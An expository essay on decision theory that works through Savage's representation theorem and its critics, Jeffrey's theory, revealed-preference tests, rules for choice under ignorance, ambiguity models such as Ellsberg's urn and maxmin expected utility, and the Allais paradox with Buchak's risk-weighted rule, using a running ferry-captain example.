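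Once events have probabilities, any act with finitely many consequences gives each consequence a probability. Savage proved that two such acts are equally good if they give the same consequences the same probabilities, so the agent can treat them as lotteries. P2 then yields von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom and P6 yields continuity, so their theorem provides utilities. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences. If the agent's preferences satisfy all seven postulates, there is a probability function P and a bounded utility function u such that f ≽ g exactly when the expected utility of f is at least that of g. P is unique, and u is unique except for the choice of scale and zero.

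Savage's theorem derives probabilities from preferences, but nobody makes decisions in that order. As Gaifman and Liu observe of Savage's omelet, the cook starts from how likely the sixth egg is to be rotten and how much he minds washing a saucer, and only then prefers one act to another. To derive probabilities, the theorem needs far more preferences than an ordinary decision supplies. Suppose we know that the captain prefers sailing direct to taking the sheltered route, and prefers the sheltered route to staying in port. Even if we also know her utilities, any probability of a storm below 6/11 fits this ranking. Savage gets a unique probability by having her rank every function from states to consequences.

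### Acts that nobody could perform

If the only possible consequences are that the passengers arrive early, late or not at all, then with two states there are 3², or nine, possible acts. The captain can't perform most of them. For example, she can't arrange an early arrival in a storm and a late one in calm weather. But she can understand what each act would involve, and could perhaps say which she would prefer.

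This description is too coarse for P3, because a late arrival after a pleasant cruise is better than a late arrival after hours of seasickness. If the consequences mention the weather, they are the six she ranked at the start, three possible only in calm weather and three only in a storm. The two states and six consequences give 6², or 36, functions from states to consequences. Only nine assign a calm-weather consequence to calm weather and a stormy one to a storm. The other 27 are contradictory, including all six constant acts, one of which gives her a fast, calm crossing in a storm.

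The problem gets worse as more kinds of weather are distinguished. Suppose there are n kinds of weather, each with m consequences that can occur in no other. There are (nm)ⁿ functions from kinds of weather to consequences, of which mⁿ are coherent, so the coherent proportion is 1/nⁿ. This is 1/4 for two kinds of weather, 1/27 for three and 1/256 for four.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an internal tension in Savage's framework. P3 is reasonable only if consequences are detailed, but it uses constant acts to define the ranking of consequences, and the details make those acts impossible. P2 adds to the difficulty. If winning nothing would bother the captain more after she turned down a guaranteed prize, the consequence has to mention that prize. There must then be a constant act that guarantees her the disappointment of losing a gamble, even though the act involves no gamble.

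Gaifman and Liu object to the attitude the agent must take to such acts. A cook can imagine a miracle that produces a six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one, but Savage's proof also requires him to take the miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside breaking the sixth egg into a saucer. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* similarly objects that the agent has to rank acts she considers impossible, such as flipping a coin to control whether there is a nuclear attack.

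One reply is that these extra comparisons do no harm. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) argues that we can add hypothetical options without forcing the agent to change her preferences among the original ones. The captain's ranking of her three real acts does stay the same when we add 33 others, but her ranking of the others determines P. If she has no opinion about them and an economist fills in the gaps, the resulting probability is partly the economist's. There can also be a great many gaps to fill. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) objects that with infinitely many states, completeness over all acts is an extremely strong assumption, and that Savage's method of proof can't be used if even some acts with finitely many consequences are missing.

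The philosopher James Dreier argued in 1996 that preferences over nonsensical acts are not such an important problem. His argument has some merit if preferences are judgements. The captain knows how much she would like a fast, calm crossing and how likely she thinks a storm is, so she could work out where an impossible act would come in her ranking. However, she would be deriving that preference from her probabilities and utilities, so it could confirm that she is consistent but could not be the source of her probabilities. The argument is weaker still if preferences are choices, because nobody can choose a contradictory act.

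Gaifman and Liu instead change the theorem, proving that two constant acts are enough as long as the agent isn't indifferent between them. Suppose one act pays the captain nothing and another pays her $1,000, whatever the weather. We assign these consequences utilities of 0 and 1 and use them as the prizes in the bets that determine her probabilities. Suppose her probability of calm weather turns out to be 0.6.

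We can find the utility of a fast, calm crossing without asking her to consider such a crossing in a storm. We start with an act that gives her this crossing in calm weather and nothing in a storm. We then look for an event within calm weather, such as "calm, and one of these sequences of coin tosses", for which a bet that pays $1,000 if the event occurs would be just as good as the act. If that event has a probability of 0.45 and calm weather has a probability of 0.6, the crossing has a utility of 0.45/0.6, or 0.75.

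The result covers only acts with finitely many consequences, which Gaifman and Liu think is all a theory of decisions needs. It still assumes that any two acts can be spliced together, so even a captain with no forecast has an act of sailing direct if it is calm and staying in port if there is a storm. But splicing leaves every consequence in the state where one of the original acts put it, so it can't create a contradiction. This seems to me a large improvement, since imagining that one had a forecast is much easier than taking a miracle seriously. The theorem depends heavily on the two remaining constant acts, though, because it measures everything else against the assumption that $1,000 is worth the same in every state.

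### When the worth of a prize depends on the state

At q = 0.5 the captain's three acts have expected utilities of 3.5, 3 and 2. Now suppose that she really thinks a storm has a probability of 0.8, but that differences between consequences matter less to her in a storm than in calm weather. Multiply all her storm utilities by 0.625 and all her calm ones by 2.5:

| Act | P(storm) = 0.5, original utilities | P(storm) = 0.8, rescaled utilities |
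|---|---|---|
| Sail direct | 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.5 | 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (−3.125) = 3.5 |
| Sheltered route | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 | 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 0 = 3 |
| Stay in port | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2 |

Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 are both 0.5, the two columns would agree for any other act, including the impossible ones. The same rescaling works for any storm probability r strictly between 0 and 1, if we multiply the storm utilities by 0.5/r and the calm ones by 0.5/(1 − r). The captain's preferences determine only the product of a state's probability and the scale of utility in that state. P3 doesn't rule this out, because rescaling leaves the order of consequences within each state unchanged. P is unique only if we first decide to use the same utility scale in every state.

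The die doesn't separate the two either. In the second column, a given gain is worth a quarter as much in a storm as in calm weather. If this holds for the $100 prize, the bet on a storm is worth q/4, in units of what $100 is worth in calm weather, and a bet on the die with probability d is worth d × (q/4 + 1 − q). These are equal at q = 2/3 when d = 1/3, and at q = 4/5 when d = 1/2. So the answers that seemed to imply a storm probability between 1/3 and 1/2 would imply one between 2/3 and 4/5. This doesn't affect which route she should take, but it would matter to another captain who wanted to use her estimate.

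The economist Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987). He imagined a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation and who thinks she is as likely to survive as a coin is to land heads. The man would still rather stake $100 on her survival than on the coin, because the money would mean little to him without her. By Savage's definition, he therefore thinks her survival more probable than heads, though he actually thinks the two equally likely. Savage replied that the difficulty was serious and that he would live with it until something better came along. He was prepared to depart from common sense to keep his framework, even saying that he wouldn't mind being hanged if it did his health and reputation no harm. Savage accepted contradictory acts like this one so that a consequence could keep the same value in every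 state.

In the extreme case, nothing that happens in a state matters to the agent. Pawitan and Lee describe someone who doesn't care what becomes of his wealth after his death. If the acts affect only his wealth, he is indifferent between all of them given a fatal accident. The accident is therefore a null event and has probability zero, however likely he thinks it is.

Frank Ramsey, who proposed a theory of this kind in 1926, was more careful on this point. According to Gaifman and Liu, he began with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as how a coin lands, and used it to measure utilities before he measured any other probabilities. He assigned utilities to whole possible worlds, so they already include the storm's own effect on the captain's welfare. Suppose she is indifferent between a world worth 3.5 for certain and a gamble that gives a world worth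 −5 if there is a storm and one worth 12 if there isn't. Her probability of a storm is then (3.5 − 12)/(−5 − 12), or 0.5.

This method requires comparing calm and stormy worlds on a common scale. *State-Dependent Utilities* makes these comparisons using hypothetical acts in which an experiment determines both the prize and the state. It proves that such acts can yield a unique utility function without any prize of constant value. The captain could consider, for example, whether she would rather have a coin toss bring her a day in port in calm weather or a day in port in a storm. If she is indifferent, as she was when she ranked her six consequences, the first column of the table is right and the second is wrong. But a coin toss cannot bring on a storm, so these acts are impossible, like the ones they replace.

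### States that depend on acts

Savage's states also have to be independent of what the agent does. Suppose the captain can have her engine overhauled before the season, which would lower her utility by 1. A season with a working engine is worth 10 and a season with a failed one is worth 0. If the states are "the engine works" and "the engine fails", skipping the overhaul gives 10 and 0, while having it done gives 9 and −1. Skipping is better in both states, so by dominance, which follows from P2 and P3, she should skip it. But that is the wrong choice if the overhaul cuts the probability of failure from 0.5 to 0.05. Her expected utility is then 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × (−1), or 8.5, with the overhaul and only 5 without it.

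The remedy is to choose states that describe how the engine would respond to each act. Assume that an overhaul never causes a failure:

| Act | Fails either way (0.05) | Fails only without an overhaul (0.45) | Works either way (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | −1 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Skip it | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Skipping no longer dominates, and the theory gives the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy redefines the states in the same way for a smoker deciding whether to quit. The states have to be ways her body might react to smoking, not how long she will live, because smoking affects how long she lives. The set of options mustn't affect the states either, which *A Savage-Like Axiomatization* assumes explicitly.

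There may always be some set of states that works, but the modeller has to know which it is. The captain's first table was wrong because she believes that overhauls prevent failures, and the modeller must know that she believes this before drawing a correct one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a more serious problem for Savage than the awkwardness of the states, because his theory was supposed to derive an agent's beliefs from her preferences.

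### Jeffrey's theory and the loss of uniqueness

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) abandons the division into acts, states and consequences. In his theory, agents have beliefs about propositions and also desire them, and an act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. If p₁, …, pₙ are mutually exclusive and cover all the ways in which p can be true, the desirability of p is

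Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p),

where P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given p. For the overhaul this gives 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × (−1), or 8.5, directly from the captain's first description of the problem. The states needn't be independent of the acts. The theory also drops Savage's enormous set of acts, because the agent ranks only propositions to which she gives a probability above zero. She never has to consider a calm crossing in a storm.

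The formula counts every correlation between an act and its results, whether or not the act causes them. If captains mostly order overhauls for old engines, overhauled engines may fail more often than others, and a captain who knows only this could find the overhaul undesirable even though it helps. Unlike Savage's agent, Jeffrey's also assigns probabilities to her own acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes report that the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities make no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have defended them.

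The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. It requires completeness, transitivity and continuity, and that every proposition can be divided into finer ones, for which coin tosses will again do. There are two further axioms:

- *Averaging.* If p and q can't both be true and q is at least as good as p, then "p or q" is at least as good as p and no better than q.
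- *Impartiality.* Suppose p and q are equally good and can't both be true. Take a proposition r that excludes both and isn't equally good. If "p or r" and "q or r" are equally good for one such r, they are equally good for every such r.

Averaging replaces the sure-thing principle, but it is weaker and doesn't by itself conflict with Allais's choices. Impartiality is a test of equal probability. If r is better than p and q, then joining r to the less probable of the two gives a higher chance of r, so indifference between "p or r" and "q or r" shows that p and q are equally probable. Jeffrey admitted that he included this axiom because the theorem needed it.

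These axioms don't determine a unique probability function. Suppose the zero point is chosen so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0, and every proposition has a desirability above −2. We can then replace each probability P with P × (1 + Des/2), and each desirability Des with Des/(1 + Des/2). The new probabilities are positive and still add up properly, because both P and P × Des do. Jeffrey's formula still holds because the product of probability and desirability is unchanged. The new desirabilities have the same order as the old ones, so they represent the same preferences.

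Suppose a storm originally has a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −1, and calm weather has a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 1.5. After the change, the storm has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and calm weather has a probability of 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7. The captain's preferences are therefore compatible with thinking a storm either more or less likely than not. If her desirabilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, any change of this kind would give some proposition a negative probability, so her preferences would determine a unique set of probabilities.

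The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, because they want to infer an agent's beliefs from her preferences. Joyce thinks Jeffrey's result is correct, because reasonable conditions on preference shouldn't be enough to determine a person's beliefs. Anyone who wants uniqueness can add axioms about which propositions the agent thinks more probable or, as Richard Bradley showed, extend her preferences to conditional propositions such as "if there is a storm, the ferry will be late". The example of the rescaled storm utilities makes Joyce's position easier to accept, because Savage's unique probability there depended on a convention about scales.

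### What finite choices can test

Savage's postulates concern all of an agent's preferences, but an observer only ever sees a few choices, and a condition like P6 has no content for a finite collection of options. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, therefore turns to a theorem that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. It applies to an agent who divides a budget between claims, each of which pays $1 in one state and nothing in the others. Suppose the captain spends $15 in one round and $27.50 in another:

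| Round | Price of a calm claim | Price of a storm claim | Calm claims bought | Storm claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.60 | $0.30 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 25 | 30 |

Assume that her utility function is concave, meaning that an extra dollar is never worth more to her when she has more money. In round 1 she bought more calm claims than storm claims, although calm claims cost twice as much, so she must think calm weather at least twice as probable as a storm. In round 2 the prices were equal and she bought more storm claims, so she must think a storm at least as probable as calm weather. Each round alone is compatible with maximising expected utility, but the two together are not.

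Echenique and Saito's condition generalises this reasoning. The observer lists pairs of payoffs, with the larger payoff first in each pair, so that each state and each round appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones. For each pair, the observer divides the price of the claim with the larger payoff by the price of the claim with the smaller payoff, then multiplies the results. The product must not exceed 1 for any such list. For the captain, the pairs are 20 and 10 from the first round and 30 and 25 from the second, and the product is (0.60/0.30) × (0.50/0.50), or 2. The balance requirement makes the unknown probabilities cancel, so the observer doesn't need to know what she believes. Echenique and Saito proved that choices satisfy the condition exactly when some positive probabilities and some increasing, concave utility function explain them.

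The captain's choices pass the weaker test of maximising some utility function over bundles of claims. Her round 2 purchases would have cost $24 at round 1 prices, when she had only $15, so she never rejected them in favour of what she bought in round 1. But her choices rule out a single probability of a storm combined with a single utility function for money.

Andrews also measures how far choices are from passing. His index E is the largest number between 0 and 1 such that the condition holds when a payoff counts as larger only if it is still larger after being multiplied by E. When E is 25/30, the captain's 30 storm claims no longer count as more than her 25 calm ones, so her index is about 0.83. He proposes such measures mainly for evaluating and training AI language models, which can answer large numbers of invented choice problems cheaply. However, he found no published test of this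 condition on their choices. He stresses that an agent can pass with absurd beliefs or terrible objectives.

The test also covers only payoffs in money and assumes that money has the same utility function in every state. The captain passes Echenique and Saito's version, which drops the second assumption. Her choices make sense if the value of an extra dollar falls steeply between $20 and $25 in calm weather, and more gently between $10 and $30 in a storm. But this explanation fits any probability of a storm strictly between 0 and 1, because rescaling her storm utilities can offset any change in that probability.

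## Choosing when probabilities are missing or risk itself matters

The captain's purchases of claims were compatible with any probability of a storm. She may not have a probability in mind, perhaps because she is new to these waters and the forecast hasn't arrived. Luce and Raiffa call this a decision under uncertainty, as opposed to one under risk, where the agent knows the probabilities. Dominance still applies, but none of the captain's three acts dominates another, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that choosing among undominated options is the hard part.

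### Four rules without probabilities

- *Maximin*, from the statistician Abraham Wald, ranks each act by its worst utility.
- *Hurwicz's rule*, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, ranks each act by α times its worst utility plus (1 − α) times its best. The agent chooses α between 0 and 1 to express her pessimism.
- *The equal-probability rule*, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives each of n states a probability of 1/n and then maximises expected utility.
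- *Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951, compares each act with the best act available in the same state. The shortfall is the act's regret in that state, and the agent picks the act whose largest regret is smallest.

| Act | Calm | Storm | Worst utility | Hurwicz score | Equal-probability score | Regret in calm, storm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sail direct | 12 | −5 | −5 | 12 − 17α | 3.5 | 0, 7 | 7 |
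| Sheltered route | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 − 6α | 3 | 6, 2 | 6 |
| Stay in port | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10, 0 | 10 |

Under maximin the captain stays in port, under minimax regret she sails behind the islands, and under equal probabilities she sails direct. Hurwicz's rule can select any of the three, depending on α, the weight it puts on each act's worst outcome. Its choice changes at α = 6/11 and α = 2/3, the same thresholds that expected utility gives for the probability of a storm. But α applies to the worst outcome whatever weather causes it, so hiring the boat out for salvage work worth −5 in calm weather and 12 in a storm would score the same as sailing direct.

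Under maximin, no gain elsewhere can justify a lower worst case. Even if a slow, calm crossing were worth 1,000 instead of 6, the captain would still stay in port. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) adds that the maximin choice can be the same whatever data a trial produces, and notes that Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic". Hurwicz's rule uses only the best and worst results of each act. With a hundred kinds of weather, an act worth 12 in ninety-nine of them and −5 in one therefore ties with an act worth 12 in one and −5 in ninety-nine.

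People find minimax regret attractive partly because it takes into account every act's shortfall in every state. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend it to elected officials, who may have to justify a decision afterward. Savage himself later listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of frequentist statistics.

### What closing the port does to minimax regret

Suppose the harbourmaster orders every ferry out, so the captain can no longer stay in port. Her best option in a storm is now the sheltered route, worth 0, instead of staying in port, worth 2. Sailing direct therefore has a regret of 5 in a storm and 0 otherwise, while the sheltered route has a regret of 0 in a storm and 6 otherwise. Because sailing direct now has the smaller maximum regret, she switches to it from the sheltered route, although nothing about the weather or either route has changed.

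This breaks the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the axiom that adding or removing an option does not change the ranking of the others. It also breaks Sen's condition α, since she rejects on the smaller menu what she chose from the larger one. Randomizing doesn't help, because the best probabilities also depend on whether the port is open. With the port open, she minimizes her largest expected regret, at about 3.8, by sailing direct with probability 4/11 and taking the sheltered route otherwise. With the port closed, she minimizes it by sailing direct with probability 6/11.

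The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. *Econometrics For Decision Making* argues, with support from Sen, that violating the axiom isn't a sound reason to dismiss the rule. Regret measures how far an act falls short of what was feasible, so it necessarily depends on the menu of options. The objection stands if the captain cares only about how the crossing goes, but if she has to answer to passengers who ask why she didn't stay in port, that option is relevant even though she rejected it.

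Comparing acts only two at a time would make the port irrelevant, but the comparisons can then form a cycle. Suppose three acts have utilities of (0, 2, 3), (3, 0, 2) and (2, 3, 0) in three states. The second act beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, because in each pair the winner's largest regret is 2 and the loser's is 3.

### Milnor's axioms

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied these rules through axioms. In the version he published in 1954, all four give a complete and transitive ranking on each menu, treat states alike however one labels them, and prefer an act that is better in every state. They also satisfy a continuity axiom. They disagree about the following conditions:

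| Condition | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Hurwicz (α below 1) | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New options don't change the ranking of old ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Splitting a state into two duplicates changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding the same bonus to every act in one state changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A coin toss between two equally good acts is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

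Milnor proved that each rule is the only one that satisfies the shared axioms together with suitable further conditions. The first and third conditions give equal probabilities, as the ferry table illustrates. By the bonus condition, subtracting 6 from every calm utility and adding 5 to every storm utility leaves the ranking unchanged. Sailing direct is now worth (6, 0) and the sheltered route (0, 5). Since the states are interchangeable, (0, 5) is as good as (5, 0), which is worse than (6, 0), so sailing direct is better. This argument depends mainly on the bonus condition, which maximin violates. If an insurer paid every ferry owner a bonus worth 8 in a storm, the worst cases would become 3 for sailing direct, 6 for the sheltered route and 2 for staying in port, and a captain following maximin would switch from staying in port to taking the sheltered route.

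The first, second and fourth conditions give maximin. By symmetry, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) are equally good. A coin toss between them is worth (0, ½, ½), and by the fourth condition it is no worse than either. Repeating the argument shows that the size of the best case doesn't affect the ranking. For minimax regret, Milnor kept the last three conditions and weakened the first, so that a new option can change the ranking only if it is the uniquely best act in some state, as the port is in a storm. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) reports a more recent set of eight axioms, from the economist Jörg Stoye, that also implies minimax regret. Hurwicz's rule replaces the fourth condition with the requirement that the ranking not depend on the zero and unit of utility.

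Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, found that the maximin result tacitly assumes that the same utilities can occur in every state. If everything that can happen in one state is better than everything that can happen in another, the states share no utilities for symmetry to apply to, and the axioms allow a rule that ignores the bad state. A single shared utility isn't enough to prevent this. The captain's calm consequences are worth 2 or more and her storm consequences 2 or less, so they overlap only at 2, and the axioms don't commit her to maximin unless she also ranks acts such as one that would give her a fast, calm crossing even in a storm.

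The second condition is the usual reason for rejecting equal probabilities. Suppose the captain distinguishes westerly storms from northerly ones, which are equally bad for her. With each of the three states given probability 1/3, the average for sailing direct falls from 3.5 to 2/3, while the sheltered route and the port tie at 2. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) concludes that there are convincing arguments against the equal-probability rule and minimax regret, and a strong one for Hurwicz's rule.

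However, Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that the duplication condition is too strong. Acts worth (2, 1) and (1, 2) tie by symmetry. Splitting the second state turns them into (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), which must still tie. If an act worth (2, 2, 1) is added, it ties with (1, 2, 2) by symmetry, and so with (2, 1, 1) by transitivity. But it is better than (2, 1, 1) in one state and no worse in the others. So anyone who accepts the duplication condition, symmetry, transitivity and the irrelevance of extra options must sometimes be indifferent between two acts when one is better in some state and worse in none.

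Hurwicz accepted such ties. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) shows that almost the same steps prove that only the best and worst cases matter. An act worth (2, x, 1), with x between 1 and 2, lies between (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1), which tie, so x makes no difference. Ignoring x seems a serious drawback of allowing states to be split freely. The alternative is to find a principled way of counting states, and Gustafsson admits that the most natural proposal would probably make the number of states grow enormously.

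### Ellsberg's urn

Agents often know some probabilities but not others. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the agent chooses between bets that pay $100 or nothing:

| Bet | Red (30) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
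| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People usually prefer "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, 1/3 in the first and 2/3 in the second. No single probability function fits these choices if people maximise expected utility and prefer more money. The first choice would then imply P(red) > P(black), and the second would imply P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the bets in each pair pay the same on yellow.

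Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *maxmin expected utility* (1989) gives the agent a set C of probability functions. She calculates an act's expected utility under each and ranks acts by the lowest result, so that f ≽ g exactly when

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)].

In the urn, let C contain every probability function with P(red) = 1/3 and P(black) = b, for b from 0 to 2/3. With utilities of 1 for $100 and 0 for nothing, "red" scores 1/3 and "black" scores 0, its lowest value, at b = 0. "Black or yellow" scores 2/3, and "red or yellow" scores 1/3, the lowest value of 1 − b, at b = 2/3. This gives both usual choices, "red" over "black" and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". The same choices follow if b ranges only from 1/4 to 5/12, because the scores are then 1/3 against 1/4 and 2/3 against 7/12.

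Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this representation for acts whose consequences are lotteries. They kept completeness, transitivity, continuity and dominance, but required independence only when the agent mixes both acts with the same constant act. They added Milnor's coin-toss condition, which here expresses aversion to ambiguity. If the agent's preferences satisfy these axioms and she isn't indifferent between all acts, there is a unique closed, convex set C, and u is unique except for its scale and zero point.

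The bets on black and yellow show why full independence cannot hold. Each scores 0 with the full range of b. A fair coin toss between them wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so it scores 1/3. Mixing "black" with "yellow" therefore raises the score, although mixing "yellow" with itself leaves it at 0.

For the captain, the rule runs from expected utility to maximin as C grows. If she thinks that q lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6, each act has its lowest expected utility at 0.6, and she takes the sheltered route. If C allows every q from 0 to 1, she stays in port. (An agent could instead rank two acts only when every probability in C agrees, but that would leave some pairs unranked.)

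### Smooth ambiguity

A set C can be small because the agent has good evidence or because she is bold, and the maxmin rule doesn't distinguish the two. The *smooth ambiguity* model of Klibanoff and colleagues (2005) does. It gives the agent a probability μ(P) for each candidate P and a function φ for her attitude to ambiguity, and it scores an act by

Σ μ(P) φ(E_P[u(f)]).

If φ is a straight line, this reduces to expected utility. If φ is concave, she dislikes acts whose expected utility varies with P. Suppose she thinks 0 and 60 black balls are equally likely, and φ is the square root function. "Red" scores √(1/3), or 0.58, against 0.41 for "black", and "black or yellow" scores 0.82 against 0.79 for "red or yellow". This rule takes every candidate P into account, whereas maxmin ignores any improvement that leaves the lowest expected utility unchanged.

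Both models evaluate an act under each candidate and then combine the results. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Aggregate then evaluate*, reverse the order. Their agent first settles on one winning chance for each bet, and these chances needn't add up as probabilities do. In their version of the urn, red pays $4, blue $6 and yellow $5, while a fourth option pays $1 for certain. An agent who gives blue a chance of 0.25 and yellow 0.28 is averse to ambiguity, because these total less than the known 2/3 chance of drawing one or the other. If she values money linearly, red, blue, yellow and the certain dollar score 1.33, 1.5, 1.4 and 1, so she bets on blue. If her utility is the square root of the payoff, they score 0.67, 0.61, 0.63 and 1, so she takes the certain dollar. She needs only two numbers for the ambiguous bets, instead of considering all 61 possible mixtures of blue and yellow balls.

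The smooth ambiguity model assumes that μ and φ stay the same however well off the agent is. Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, cites a 2019 experiment by Aurélien Baillon and Laetitia Placido that rejected constant ambiguity aversion and found that aversion tends to fall as people become better off. Ozbek's model lets both μ and φ depend on the act's overall value v, so that an act is at least as good as a certain utility of v when Σ μᵥ(P) φᵥ(E_P[u(f)]) ≥ φᵥ(v). He describes choices that would reveal whether people at higher levels of v weight the candidate distributions differently or mind the ambiguity less.

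Researchers still dispute how common the aversion is. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, cites three studies, one of them his own, that found little of it. The results seem to depend mainly on whether subjects suspect the experimenter of manipulating the draw. Subjects who do have an ordinary reason to avoid bets on an unknown mixture. But Binmore concedes that expected utility theory performs reasonably well only after experimenters also screen out subjects who fail some other test of rationality.

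### The Allais choices

Known probabilities don't remove every difficulty. Maurice Allais's challenge concerns pairs of lotteries like these, with 100 equally likely tickets:

| Option | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,500 | $0 | $2,400 |
| C | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| D | $2,500 | $0 | $0 |

Many people choose A over B because A is certain, and D over C because 33 and 34 chances in a hundred seem about the same and D pays more. Let G be a gamble with a 33/34 chance of $2,500 and a 1/34 chance of nothing. Then A gives a 0.34 chance of $2,400 and a 0.66 chance of $2,400, while B gives a 0.34 chance of G and the same 0.66 chance of $2,400. C and D are A and B with the 0.66 chance of $2,400 replaced by a 0.66 chance of nothing. By independence, a person prefers A to B exactly when they prefer $2,400 to G, and prefers C to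 D under the same condition.

Preferring A to B requires 0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and preferring D to C requires the opposite inequality. No utility function can therefore produce both preferences, even one in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the last.

### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

The philosopher Lara Buchak adds a third element to utilities and probabilities, a function r that expresses how much the agent cares about doing better than the worst case. It increases from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. Order an act's consequences from worst to best, x₁, …, xₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

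u(x₁) + Σ r(pᵢ) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], for i from 2 to n,

where pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better. The agent starts from the worst case and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of its probability. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) is below p, she gives the improvements less weight and so tends to play safe. Van Oosten and Wang list a rule of the same form, John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility (1982), among models of choice under risk. Buchak defends hers as a standard of rationality.

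Let r(p) = p^1.3 and let utility equal the number of dollars.

- A scores 2,400.
- B scores 0.99^1.3 × 2,400 + 0.33^1.3 × 100, or about 2,392.5.
- C scores 0.34^1.3 × 2,400, or about 590.4.
- D scores 0.33^1.3 × 2,500, or about 591.6.

So the agent prefers A to B and D to C. Losing one ticket in a hundred matters more to her when she starts from certainty. The fall from 1 to 0.99 reduces r by 0.0130, but the fall from 0.34 to 0.33 reduces it by only 0.0094. With linear utility, she has both preferences only if the exponent is in a narrow range, between about 1.16 and 1.37.

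The same r changes the captain's route. At q = 0.5, the better weather gets a weight of 0.5^1.3, or about 0.41. Sailing direct scores −5 + 0.41 × 17, or about 1.9, compared with about 2.4 for the sheltered route and 2 for the port. She therefore takes the sheltered route, whereas she would sail direct if she maximized expected utility.

### Are the Allais choices mistakes?

Buchak's argument that they are rational starts from the fact that two acts can have the same expected utility even though one guarantees a decent result and the other might leave the agent with nothing. An agent who will face a gamble thousands of times can expect to receive roughly the average, but an agent who faces it once gets only one of its outcomes. If her own values determine how good each outcome is, it's hard to see why they can't also determine how much a guarantee is worth.

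If an agent expects winning nothing to be more disappointing in B, after turning down a certain $2,400, than in D, treating the two as different outcomes preserves the independence axiom. This doesn't work for an agent who values the guarantee itself but doesn't expect to feel any worse about losing in B, as may be the case for some people.

Savage took the opposite view. Binmore recounts that when Savage was told that his answers to Allais's questions were inconsistent, he revised them. The table of tickets shows why, since tickets 35–100 pay the same within each pair and the rest of the table is identical in both pairs, so a reason for preferring A to B seems to be equally a reason for preferring C to D. On this view, the inconsistent choices resemble an optical illusion that disappears once the problem is laid out properly. But an agent who studies the table and still prefers A and D has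 made no error of arithmetic, and Savage's experience gives her no reason to revise her choices as he did.

A sequential version of the problem is meant to supply that reason. Suppose tickets 35–100 pay $2,400. If the agent draws a ticket from 1 to 34, she learns this but not the exact number, and then chooses between $2,400 and G. Before the draw, planning to take the money amounts to A and planning to gamble amounts to B, so the agent with r(p) = p^1.3 plans to take the money. But once she learns that her ticket is in this range, G is worth (33/34)^1.3 × 2,500, or about 2,404.8, so she gambles.

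If she foresees this, she will pay $5 before the draw to have the gamble removed. She then has $2,395 for certain, which she prefers to B's 2,392.5, but she could have had $2,400 for certain by not paying and then taking the money. An expected utility maximiser never gets into this position, because she ranks the money and G the same way before and after the draw.

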